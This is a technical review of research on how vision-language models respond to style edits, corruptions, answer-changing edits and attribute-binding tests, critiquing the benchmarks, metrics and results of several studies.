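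Each measure also has weaknesses. In *Beyond Plausibility*, scores for how closely an image resembled a reference picture barely changed under mild blur but fell when the image was shifted or rescaled by 1%. Pixel distance probably has the same weakness. If an editor moved the frame slightly, the change would seem severe, and the tester would match it with noise that is too strong, which would make the edit look mild by comparison.

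Feature distance is less sensitive to small movements, but a small distance does not guarantee that a change is harmless. In one model Wani and colleagues tested, shifts, rescaling, rotation and added text moved the internal representation by 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.31 for their control. Alterations of these kinds still changed answers. The choice of encoder also matters. If the tester measures distance with the VLM's own encoder, matching removes much of the difference that arises in the encoder, so the comparison mostly concerns what happens after that stage.

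Human accuracy is the most useful measure for finding out whether a model's performance drops more than a person's would. But it is expensive to collect, and it can't distinguish between mild treatments, because people handle them all almost perfectly. For *Dysca*, a benchmark of generated pictures, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used human judgement only to limit how strong the corruptions could be, removing those that left people unable to tell an image's content or style. This keeps impossible items out of the test, but it doesn't make the remaining corruptions equally hard.

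Testing each treatment at several strengths avoids relying on a single match. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) did this in *CNS-Bench*, testing more than 40 image classifiers on generated changes of style and weather. They trained small slider-like add-ons for an image generator, so that the same scene can have a little snow or a lot. The add-ons stay off during the first quarter of the generation steps, which fix most of the picture's structure. The resulting images have similar but not necessarily identical layouts.

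For some styles, the ranking of the classifiers changed with the style's strength. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low setting and worse at a high one. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, while most failures with the cartoon style occurred around one setting. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that a classifier may at that point start to label the picture "comic book", one of its categories. A comparison at a single strength would not have shown either result.

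Their work also shows that filtering can change how severe the edits appear. An earlier CLIP-based filter, meant to remove pictures that no longer showed the right object, also discarded 36% of the good pictures, while their own filter discarded 12%. The good pictures that CLIP rejected tended to be hard ones, so the accuracy drop looked smaller. Pixel-level corruptions are not normally filtered this way, so a filtered set of edits would look mild in comparison.

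### Painting styles and corruptions in MMDT

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for the safety and reliability of multimodal models, applied both corruptions and style edits to photographs from COCO. The corruptions were zoom blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation, all at level 3 of ImageNet-C's five severity levels. For the style edits, InstructPix2Pix, an early instruction-following editor, redrew each photograph as a Van Gogh, an oil painting or a watercolour. The questions covered object recognition, counting, spatial reasoning and attributes.

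The team first tested three older VLMs (a LLaVA model, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL) on the full set. The percentages imply 400 questions for each task, and each model answered the same questions under all six treatments. The team then selected 960 harder items that these models had answered correctly with the original image and wrongly with an altered one, and tested seven other models on them: GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2, LLaVA, CogVLM and InternVL2. The table shows the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the models and the three treatments of each kind.

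| Task | Corruptions, full set | Styles, full set | Corruptions, hard set | Styles, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 6.8 | 4.5 | 16.3 | 12.4 |
| Counting | 3.2 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 7.8 |
| Spatial reasoning | 3.0 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
| Attributes | 3.1 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 15.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models are more robust to the styles than to the corruptions on most tasks, and the table supports this. On the hard set, all seven models lost less overall under the styles, although LLaVA's drops were nearly equal (10.1 points under styles and 10.2 under corruptions). GPT-4o fell from 62.5% to 50.6% under corruptions and from 60.5% to 52.7% under styles. InternVL2 lost the most, 20.8 points under corruptions and 14.0 under styles, and CogVLM lost the least, 5.8 and 2.6.

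However, the hard set is a poor basis for comparing the treatments. Each treatment has its own items, about 40 per task, chosen because that treatment had caused a failure, so the set hides how often each treatment causes failures. On the full set, the LLaVA model lost 5.5 points under zoom blur but only 0.2 in the watercolour version. Some losses are also not failures of perception. GPT-4V refused to answer some questions about heavily distorted images, and it scored 0% on counting under zoom blur.

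The full set is much closer to a fair comparison, but its overall result depends heavily on zoom blur, the only one of the three corruptions that disturbs the overall layout. Averaged over all four tasks, the corruptions lowered scores by 4.0 points and the styles by 2.8. Without zoom blur, the corruptions lowered scores by 3.0 points, almost the same as the styles. *MMDT* therefore provides little evidence that corruptions do more harm than styles when both are meant to keep the layout.

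The severities of the style edits and the corruptions were not matched, so even the remaining difference has no clear meaning. Noise at the third level lowered the LLaVA model's score by 0.4 points, and a higher level would probably have lowered it more. The style images for the full set also received no further curation, so if InstructPix2Pix left some photographs nearly unchanged, the styles would look milder than they are.

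Attributes are the exception to the general pattern. On the hard set, six of the seven models lost more accuracy on attributes under styles than under corruptions. On the full set, only the LLaVA model showed a clear difference, losing 5.4 points under styles and 1.8 under corruptions. InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL lost about the same amount under both.

Most of the attribute loss on the full set came from the Van Gogh style, which lowered accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on attributes but only 0.8 on spatial reasoning. The oil and watercolour styles lowered attribute accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, slightly less than the corruptions did. A plausible reason for the larger Van Gogh loss is that the style changes colours, so some of the original answers may no longer be correct. The attribute questions in *MMDT* cover colour, shape, material and emotion, and separate results for colour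 would have helped to test this explanation.

### Made-up names for altered objects

Tür and colleagues applied a wider range of changes to the same starting images. Their Novel Visual References Dataset contains 90 objects: 30 familiar ones (such as a chair), 30 combinations (such as a cross between a boar and a toaster), and 30 that resemble nothing in the real world. Each appears on a white background and has an invented name, such as "blomwich" for the chair.

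Five of the 11 kinds of change are simple image operations: noise, pixelation, compression, a colour filter and a change of scale. The other six use generative editing to change the texture, background or artistic style, deform the shape, add parts, or remove parts. Each kind of change has up to 20 levels. For most of the generative changes, the editor works on its own previous output, so errors can accumulate in later images. For the texture series, the editor instead makes one fully textured version, and a program blends it with the original in 20 steps. Pixel distance therefore grows in equal steps, which would make this series easy to match with noise, but a half-blended picture looks more like a transparent overlay than a half-changed material.

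In the main comparison between models and people, each model sees the original object with its invented name, then an altered version. It rates from 1 to 7 how strongly it agrees that both could have the same name. The models were Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini-2.5 Flash. Thirty people rated 800 pairs in the same way, with three ratings for each pair.

Structural changes lowered the models' ratings most. Ratings for added parts, removed parts and deformed shapes started at about 6 at the first level, and fell to between 1 and 2 when many parts were removed. Texture changes had a smaller effect, mainly on GPT-4o Mini and Molmo2. Resizing and colour filters left ratings close to 7, except that Molmo2 rated colour changes below 5. People's ratings also fell most steeply for added and removed parts, followed by deformed shapes and rougher styles. Across image pairs,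 the rank correlation between models and people ranged from about 0.69 for Idefics3 on changed backgrounds to 0.93 for GPT-4o Mini. The larger effect of structure fits the shape bias that researchers have measured with cue-conflict images, but this study used new objects and changed only one thing at a time.

When shapes were deformed or parts removed, people stopped accepting the name much sooner than the models did. By level 10, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last level, people rated the invented objects about two points lower than the familiar ones, while the models rated both about equally. People and models gave similar ratings for changes of texture and colour.

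A tendency to agree may explain some of the models' high ratings. Tür and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL the same question about 1,000 pairs of completely different objects. Its most common rating was 3, but it gave 30% of the pairs a 6. The team expected people to answer 1 or 2 but did not test anyone on these pairs. A 6 from this model after a texture change is therefore weak evidence that it has recognised the same object. The team did not run this check on the other four models.

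Models can also use an object's real name instead of the invented one. In another experiment, the models filled in a missing caption after seeing the named object among several other captioned pictures. They used the invented name least often for familiar objects, and GPT-4o Mini preferred the ordinary name particularly strongly. A model that writes "chair" instead of "blomwich" has recognised the object but not adopted the new word.

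The dataset applies corruptions and edits to the same 90 objects, but it supports only a limited comparison between them. Level 10 of noise is not equal in strength to level 10 of a new texture, and the human ratings mostly cover the generative changes, so there is little basis for matching the two by human judgement. More importantly, the question is whether a name still applies, and there is no single correct rating. A chair obscured by noise is still a chair, so a high rating is reasonable even when the picture is hard to see. The large losses from noise in some of Saxena and colleagues' models are compatible with this result because those models had to answer questions about details, whereas here they would only have needed to see that the object was still roughly the same.

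### Partial comparisons

Other studies include both kinds of change, or fall between them, without applying both to the same pictures. *Dysca* has 51 artistic styles and a separate set of corrupted images, with questions on 20 kinds of perception. Its corruptions alter existing pictures, but a generator makes each styled picture from a text description. A watercolour mug and a photographed mug will therefore differ in position and shape as well as style.

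In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) aim for changes larger than pixel-level corruptions but smaller than a switch to a different type of image. A language model adds details to a caption, an image generator draws the new caption, and an object detector checks that the answer is still visible. Gemma-4 12B then selects the images that are hardest for it, and the process repeats up to three times. The tested VLMs' accuracy fell by about 23%.

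The result can't show whether unusual surfaces are harder than noise, because every picture has a new layout and the selection favours failures. Sivakumar and colleagues also kept only questions whose answer is a physical object, removing those about colour, side and number because the edits could change the answers. This avoids the problem that may affect the Van Gogh images in *MMDT*, but the remaining questions can't test attribute grounding.

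The choice of corruptions can also bias a comparison. Chandhok and colleagues tested both corruptions and changed backgrounds. Because many common corruptions do little harm to VLMs, they concentrated on those with larger effects. That is sensible for finding where a model loses information, but an average over those corruptions would overstate how harmful corruptions are in general.

The missing comparison between edits and corruptions would be easy to add using the paired photographs of Wu and colleagues. The photographs already come with questions and checked edits, and a program could add noise or blur to the same originals. The tester would need to leave out edits that add objects, and to report results for lighting and material edits separately.

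### What the comparison isolates

When the photographs, questions and model are the same, any difference between the accuracy drops from edits and corruptions has to come from what each treatment did to the images, including how much it changed them, any damage from the editor, and answers that no longer fit. Matching severity controls for the amount of change, at least by the chosen measure. Starting both treatments from a no-change edit and checking the edited images controls for much of the rest. The remaining difference shows whether the model loses less accuracy when visual evidence is missing or when the appearance is unusual.

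Comparing tasks can show that styles and corruptions affect models in different ways, even when their severity is not well matched. On the full *MMDT* set, accuracy fell less under the styles than under the corruptions for recognition, counting and spatial reasoning, but more for attributes. A difference in strength can't easily explain this, because weaker styles should have reduced accuracy less on every task. The result does not yet show that the models attach attributes to the wrong objects, since the styles may have changed the attributes themselves. A clearer test would turn a mug in the image to wood and ask for the colour of an untouched kettle, then ask the same question with noise of matched severity instead of the edit.

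## Edits that should change the answer

A model that ignores the image loses no accuracy when edits preserve the correct answer. A stable score is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the tester also shows that the model changes its answer when an edit changes the correct answer.

### Why an answer can stay the same

A model that does use the image can also give stable answers for reasons that have little to do with robust recognition:

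| Reason for the stable answer | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the typical answer | It calls the kettle silver because most kettles are | Ask without the image, then give the kettle an unusual colour |
| The rest of the scene suggests the object | It infers a mug from the kettle and the counter | Replace the mug with something else |
| The question needs very little of the image | A rough glimpse is enough to recognise a kitchen | Ask about details, and check that heavy damage to the image lowers the score |
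| The model favours one answer | It says "yes" to most questions | Use equal numbers of questions for each correct answer |
| Other evidence still supports the answer | The handle still identifies a mug with a new surface | Accept the answer, or edit the other evidence too |

Testing a model without the image reveals only some of the cases in which it answers from what is typical rather than what is shown. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of images in which an edit changed a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. A small Qwen model gave the correct count for 138 of the original images but only six of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. The model may have recognised the animal and then recalled how many legs it normally has. Removing the image would also have prevented it from recognising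 the animal, so a fall in accuracy would have wrongly suggested that it had been counting.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each photograph and fills the gap with background to test whether a model can infer the object from the rest of the scene. If the model still detects the object, the surroundings were enough to suggest it, so the original photograph is a poor test of whether the model located the object itself.

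### Objects that are no longer there

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured how often models still say an object is present after it has been removed. They used POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, and chose 117 items where the correct answer was "yes". They altered each object in three ways, by painting its pixels black, painting the whole box around it black, and having a Gemini model replace it with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

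| Model | Original | Object black | Box black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Lan and colleagues suggest that the surrounding scene may be enough to keep a model answering "yes" when the object is blacked out. But a glove-shaped black patch still shows the outline of a baseball glove, and a black box could have a glove behind it, so "yes" can be a reasonable guess. Replacing the object is a cleaner test because the correct answer is clearly "no", yet the models still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the images. With only 117 images, a measured rate of 35% could plausibly be from 27% to 44%, so the differences among the Qwen and InternVL models mean little.

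Something in the rest of the photograph probably suggested the missing object, since the wording of the question alone doesn't seem to explain these answers. When Lan and colleagues showed a blank image with the options "yes", "no" and "unknown", six of seven models almost never answered "yes". However, a model may treat a completely blank image as a special case.

The models did respond to the missing object, but often too weakly to change the answer. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin:

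margin = log p(yes) − log p(no)

The average margin was 4.56 on the originals, or odds of about 96 to 1 in favour of "yes". It fell to 2.20, or 9 to 1, when the object was black, and to 1.05, or about 3 to 1, after replacement. With a blank image, the odds were close to even. A tester who can read a model's probabilities can therefore detect changes that don't show up in its accuracy or flip rate.

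POPE also shows why overly easy questions are a problem. Painting the top half of every photograph black lowered the models' accuracy from 94–98% to 85–89%. Deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models, although the encoder had already spread information between tokens, so less than three quarters of the information was lost. If a model can answer most questions from half a photograph, a small accuracy drop after a change of texture is little evidence of how well it handles textures.

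### Small edits that must flip the answer

*VisualFLIP* consists of 687 image pairs, each with one question whose correct answer differs between the two images. Programs drew 515 of the pairs, and the other 172 came from editing images in an existing set of visual maths problems. The edits change a count, an attribute, a position or a visible rule, such as the angle of a mirror in a puzzle about a beam of light.

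Pair accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model answers both images correctly. The collapse rate is calculated only on pairs for which it answers at least one image correctly:

collapse rate = pairs with the same answer to both images / pairs with at least one correct answer

A model that always says "red" would have a pair accuracy of 0%. On pairs in which one of the two mugs is red, its collapse rate would be 100%. The table shows both measures, in percent, for seven of the 24 models.

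| Model | Pair accuracy, attributes | Collapse rate, attributes | Pair accuracy, all | Collapse rate, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5 | 4.5 | 81.2 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.5 | 3.4 | 80.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.4 | 5.7 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.9 | 1.7 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 19.0 | 60.1 | 26.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 61.7 | 23.3 | 50.6 |

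The best models from 2026 rarely repeat an answer, while GPT-4o and the Qwen3-VL models often do. Qwen3-VL-8B, which held up well under several corruptions in *VLM-RobustBench*, repeated its answer on 61.5% of the attribute pairs where it got at least one answer right. Part of its stability under corruption could therefore come from not responding to the image. But the *VisualFLIP* puzzles are much harder than most *VLM-RobustBench* questions, so the result may not carry over. The attribute category includes printed numbers and shapes as well as colours.

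A model can have a low collapse rate and still be inaccurate. Kimi K2.6 has the lowest overall rate in the table but solves only 41.6% of the pairs. It may often change its answer to another wrong one, and the collapse rate also doesn't count empty answers as repeats.

These figures come from asking about each image in a separate conversation. When the researchers showed the edited image after the original in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus often repeated its earlier answer. Its collapse rate rose from 6.8% to 39.2%, although the two rates come from slightly different sets of pairs. A tester who wants to measure how a model reads images should therefore start a new conversation for each version.

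### Changing one colour or swapping two

If the only red thing in a picture turns blue, a model can pass the test just by detecting that the red is gone. *CompoSET* includes a harder edit that swaps the colours of two objects, so both colours are present before and after.

The benchmark has 1,776 pairs of images, built from 80 generated scenes with about 22 edits each. At least six of its 16 edit types can leave every outline in place. These change an object's colour, pattern, material or transparency, or swap the colours or materials of two objects. Other types change counts, positions, actions or poses. On average, 8% of the pixels differ between an original and its edited version.

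The main results concern 22 image–text matching models such as CLIP, which turn an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and compare them. Each item has two images and two captions, for example "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin", so the model scores four pairings. It passes if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones. Four of the 24 possible orders of the scores meet this condition, so random scoring would pass 16.7% of the items.

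The best model passed 13.9%. When the edit changed one object's colour, the models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the items. When it swapped two colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8%. The exception, DreamLIP, passed 18.6%. Its training used detailed captions, which may have helped it link colours to objects.

*CompoSET* interprets scores below chance on the swaps as a systematic preference for the wrong pairing, but a simpler explanation is that the model can't tell the two images apart. Such a model would prefer the same caption for both images and fail every item, even with no preference for wrong pairings. Similarly, a model that always answers "red" does worse than random guessing when both answers in a pair have to be right.

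These results don't directly show how a VLM that answers in text would do, because a matching model compresses the whole image into one list of numbers, while the language model in most current VLMs receives many visual tokens. In a small separate test, models chose between captions or between images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of the 200 items, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0%. Some errors came from the format, as Gemini chose the correct image 76.5% of the time when that image came first but only 30.0% when it came second. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which balances this bias but doesn't remove the errors it causes.

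### When keeping the answer is correct

A model's answer can remain right after a piece of the visual evidence for it changes. A car without headlights still has tyres and a windscreen, so a model that continues to call it a car is right. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a model's answer and its explanation separately.

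One test is to ask a VLM a question and have it explain its answer, then edit something that the explanation mentions and ask again. The new answer has to fit the edited image, and the new explanation can't rely on evidence that the edit removed. In one example, a model cited the strings of a racket. After an editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings.

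The test covered six models and 300 images with questions, and a language model judged the results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a suitable answer after 71% of the first edits but a suitable explanation after only 61%, so a model can give an acceptable answer while describing something that is no longer in the picture. Averaged over all edits, Gemini's answer and explanation were both suitable about 60% of the time, compared with 44% to 57% for the other models. The exact figures depend on the judge. Gemini's score fell from 60% to 54% when GPT-5.2 replaced a Qwen model both as judge and in choosing the evidence to edit. Changing the image editor moved the score by only about one percentage point.

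An edit meant to change the answer should therefore leave nothing that supports the old one.

### A joint score for both kinds of edit

A joint score combines the two requirements. Each item has an original image, an answer-preserving edit and an answer-changing edit, and it counts only if the model answers all three correctly:

joint score = (1/N) Σ oᵢ × pᵢ × cᵢ

N is the number of items. For item i, oᵢ, pᵢ and cᵢ are 1 if the model answers correctly on the original image, the answer-preserving edit and the answer-changing edit respectively, and 0 otherwise. The model therefore has to keep its answer after the answer-preserving edit and switch to the new correct answer after the answer-changing edit.

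Take 100 photographs of red mugs and the question "what colour is the mug?". The answer-preserving edit turns the wooden counter to marble, and the answer-changing edit gives the mug a new colour. These results are invented:

| Model | Original | Marble counter | New mug colour | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "red" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reads the image | 96% | 93% | 90% | 86% |

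With the marble counter edit, the model that always answers "red" loses no accuracy, while the model that uses the image loses 3 points. A test with only this edit would rank the worse model higher, but the joint score ranks them correctly.

To calculate a joint score, the tester has to record the three answers for each item together, because averages don't show whether the errors fall on the same items. With the averages in the table, the second model's joint score could be anywhere from 79% to 90%.

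Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, combined similar measures for yes/no questions about photographs before and after they removed objects. The first is the share of questions about removed objects that the model answers correctly both before and after the removal. The second is the share of questions about the remaining objects for which its answer stays the same. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model that always says "yes" gets zero. But each share is averaged separately over many images, so a model can score well without often succeeding at both on the same image.

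*VisualFLIP* also compared its answer-changing edits with edits of the same size in parts of the image that don't affect the answer. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% of the answer-changing edits but kept it after only 60% of the irrelevant ones. If the same items received both edits, it changed its answer after the first kind and kept it after the second on 41% to 60% of items. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer 96% of the time and kept it 98% of the time, so the same calculation gives 94% to 96%. These figures count any changed answer, even a wrong one, so both ranges could be lower if only correct answers counted.

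*SABRE* uses a strict score of this kind for unusual materials, but without an answer-preserving edit. For a ceramic mug edited to look furry, the model must say whether the mug is ceramic and whether it is furry, in both the original and the edited image. It scores only if all four answers are correct. Always answering "yes" would get 50% of the individual questions right but give a strict score of 0%, while random guessing would give a strict score of 6.25%. Six models had strict scores between 28% and 52%.

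*SABRE* keeps only items that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong during construction, so these scores don't show how models do on unusual materials in general. Yet Gemini 3.5 Flash later passed 52% of the texture cases, tying for the best score. Reviewers could correct questions, answers and images after the selection, which may explain some of these passes.

Strict scores are also lower than ordinary accuracy because a model must answer every version of an item correctly. If a model answers each of three versions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its strict score is 0.9³, or 73%. It makes more sense to compare this score with people's strict score on the same items than with ordinary accuracy.

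Both the edit meant to change the answer and the edit meant to preserve it need checking. One question in *VICO* is where a street lamp is in relation to a sculpture. The original answer was "left of". An edit that should have changed only the difficulty changed the answer to "right of", and the edited image contained several lamps and objects that looked like sculptures. A model that correctly changed its answer would fail the answer-preserving part of the joint score. The two edits should also come from the same editor and be similar in size, so that a model can't pass by changing its answer whenever an image looks heavily edited.

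### Was the edit too weak?

A model that keeps its answer has made an error only if the edit is clear enough to see. If an editor turns a red mug very slightly orange, "red" is still a fair answer. In *VisualFLIP*, models repeated their answers less often when the edit changed more of the relevant elements. This could mean that models overlook small but visible changes, or that some of the smallest edits are too faint to see. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but did not measure how well people answered the questions.

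*MissingBench-Verified* provides that measurement for photographs with a missing part, such as a kettle without its spout. Its reviewers were about 98% accurate on the edited images and averaged 4.3 seconds per answer over the whole test. Nine models from 2026 answered 94% to 100% of the questions about the originals correctly, but recognised that the part was missing in only 40% to 70% of the edited images. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at 70.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%. Most of the reviewers answered correctly on each of the 73 items that all nine models missed, so weak edits can't explain failures of this size.

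When the researchers told the models that an object detector hadn't found the part, every model did better, but 44% to 85% of the initial errors remained, depending on the model. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL-8B distinguished edited images from originals better than the model's answers did. This suggests that the model encoded a difference that it didn't use in its answers, but the probe may have detected traces of editing instead of the missing part.

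Removing a part changes the layout, but the same blind check works for edits to colour and material. If the reviewers still answer "red" after an edit meant to change that answer, the tester should strengthen the edit or drop the item.

Automatic checks are less strict. Ding and colleagues require an edit to change more than 10% of the pixels in the target area and less than 30% of those outside it, so a faint or partial edit could pass. Two people reviewed 128 of the edits and agreed with each other on 87% of them about whether the edit was valid. The automatic check matched one reviewer's judgments 90% of the time and the other's 95%.

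An edit can also leave evidence for the old answer. Moon and colleagues found shadows and fragments after removing objects automatically, and note that a leftover tail would suggest a cat to both people and models. They had annotators clean up these images by hand. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) repeated its object removals with a second, very different editor. The gap between people and models remained, so the first editor's way of removing objects probably did not cause it.

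## Whether models attach attributes to the right place

A model can detect that a red mug has turned blue without identifying which object the colour belongs to. Testing whether it attaches colours to the right objects requires a scene with several objects in several colours.

### The binding problem

Suppose a picture shows a red cube on the left and a blue ball on the right. Three other pictures contain exactly the same parts:

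| Picture | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red cube | blue ball |
| 2 | blue ball | red cube |
| 3 | blue cube | red ball |
| 4 | red ball | blue cube |

A model that reports something red, something blue, a cube and a ball has named the contents correctly but has not shown that it can tell the pictures apart. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the task of working out which features belong together. A layout-preserving edit can turn picture 1 into picture 3 by swapping the colours of the cube and the ball, but turning picture 1 into picture 2 requires moving the objects.

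Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure binding in bits. They describe each scene with two codes. The feature code F records which features appear anywhere in the scene, and the object code O records which combinations appear, such as "red cube on the left". If Z is a model's internal representation of the picture, then

binding information = I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

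where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before looking at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the four pictures are equally likely, H(O) is 2 bits. The feature code is the same for all of them, so a representation that held only the feature code would supply none of the 2 bits. Knowing the cube's colour supplies one bit, and knowing its position supplies the other.

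People make binding errors too. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, review research showing that people often mix up the features of similar objects when they have to judge a crowded display quickly. With more time, they avoid this by attending to one object at a time.

### Errors among objects of the same kind

A row of parked cars is a good test of binding because the word "car" could refer to any of them. For *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images with groups of three to six objects of one kind and wrote 9,580 questions about them. Some questions ask for the colour of the object at a given position, such as the leftmost car. Others ask for the position of the object with a given colour, the colour of an object's neighbour, or a yes/no answer.

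A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it matches the colour or position of another object in the group. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of misbindings in which that other object was next to the correct one.

| Model | Correct | Misbinding | Matches no object in the group | Misbindings from a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 84.6 |
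| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 78.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 7.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 7.1 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 6.9 | 77.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 7.9 | 78.7 |

For every model except Gemini, misbinding (giving another object's colour or position) was more common than naming something that matched no object in the group. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these two errors. Qwen3-VL-Plus was slightly more accurate than Gemini but misbound attributes more often.

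Xu and colleagues take the high share of wrong objects that are next to the target as evidence that nearby objects interfere with one another. The effect is smaller than it looks, because 391 of the 529 groups have only three objects. In a row of n objects, a wrong object chosen at random is next to the target with an average probability of 2/n. Over all the groups in the benchmark, the chance level is about 60%, compared with the observed 77% to 85%. Some question types raise the chance level further. For example, if the question is about the car to the right of the red car, a model that merely repeats "red" has named a neighbour's colour.

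The misbinding rate can also include errors that have little to do with binding. If a model is asked where the red car is in a row of cars, every wrong position belongs to another car, so even a wrong blind guess counts as misbinding.

To help show how much of the misbinding rate comes from competition between objects, Xu and colleagues cropped images to the target object, with a small margin, and asked for its colour. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these questions rose from 47.9% to 68.1%, and its misbinding rate fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, so the other objects had probably caused many of its errors. The misbinding rate fell only from 14.6% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-VL, and it rose from 7.2% to 9.0% for Gemini.

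Cropping removes most of the neighbouring objects from view, so a model can't easily copy their colours. Many of the wrong answers that still match another object's colour are probably misreadings that match by chance, although a crop can include part of a neighbour. Some of the misbinding measured in the stronger models may therefore be ordinary errors in naming colours.

Asking the models to list every object from left to right before answering lowered InternVL3's misbinding rate from 14.0% to 9.7% and raised its accuracy slightly. But LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by 22.6 points with the longer prompt.

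### Linking a picture to a list

Binding can also fail between a picture and a text about it. In *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities*, Alonso, Azkune and colleagues (2025) built a test called MATE from computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple solids. Each picture comes with a text list of the same objects that leaves out one attribute. For example, a question might ask for the name of the red object when the list gives names but no colours. The model must find the red object in the picture, identify it as the only cylinder, and look up the cylinder's name in the list.

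People answered 97.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 83.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 80.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 77.8% for GPT-4o. All three models scored about 99% when a question required only the picture or only the list, so most of the difficulty lay in connecting the two. The number of objects also affected accuracy. In scenes with ten objects, Claude scored 70.5% even when the prompt led it through the task step by step, while people scored 95.8%.

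The out-of-scene error rate is the share of wrong answers that match no object in the scene. Suppose the red object is called Object_0 and the model answers "Object_3". If the scene contains an Object_3, the model has picked the wrong object; otherwise, it has invented a name. The rate was 3.6% for Claude, 4.4% for GPT-4o and 7.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, but 47.1% for Molmo and 83.5% for Llama 3.2.

Alonso and colleagues conclude that most errors by models with low out-of-scene error rates are failures to link the right objects. A low rate does rule out invented objects as the main cause, but it can't explain why a model picked a particular wrong object. When the answer is a name from the list, a model that chose from the list at random would also have a rate of zero. Qwen2.5-VL's results are better evidence of a linking problem, because it did worse when it needed two or three attributes, rather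 than one, to single out an object.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the information or failed to use it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, can show that the information is present, but later stages of the model may be unable to read it, as *Response Wide Shut?* found for object names in BLIP-2. A causal intervention tests whether those numbers affect the answer by replacing some of them, often with numbers from a run on a different picture.

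CLIP, which compares a list of numbers for an image with another for a caption, encodes the colour of each object but makes little use of this information when matching images to captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP pictures of two coloured solids, each with a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. CLIP scored the correct caption higher only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But a probe on the image encoder's numbers identified the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy, even for pairings of colour and object absent from the probe's training.

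A probe that detected only which two colours were in the picture would be right half the time, so 50% is a better baseline than the 12% expected from choosing at random among the eight colours. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to register which attributes were present without linking them to objects, and a probe on those encoders' image output reached 66%. The 96% is far higher, so CLIP's image numbers do record which colour goes with which object. However, the comparison with the caption does not use this information. A single linear transformation of the text numbers improved the matching without changing either encoder. The same problem may have contributed to the very low scores of CLIP-type models on the colour swaps in *CompoSET*.

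Huang and colleagues probed several vision encoders and found that, in scenes with multiple objects, the one token that summarises the whole image holds less than half of the binding information, while the tokens for the separate image patches together hold nearly all of it. This is consistent with the high accuracy of the CLIP probe, because scenes with two objects contain few combinations to keep apart. Most text-generating VLMs receive many patch tokens, so the link between colour and object probably reaches the language model in many cases where the answer is wrong.

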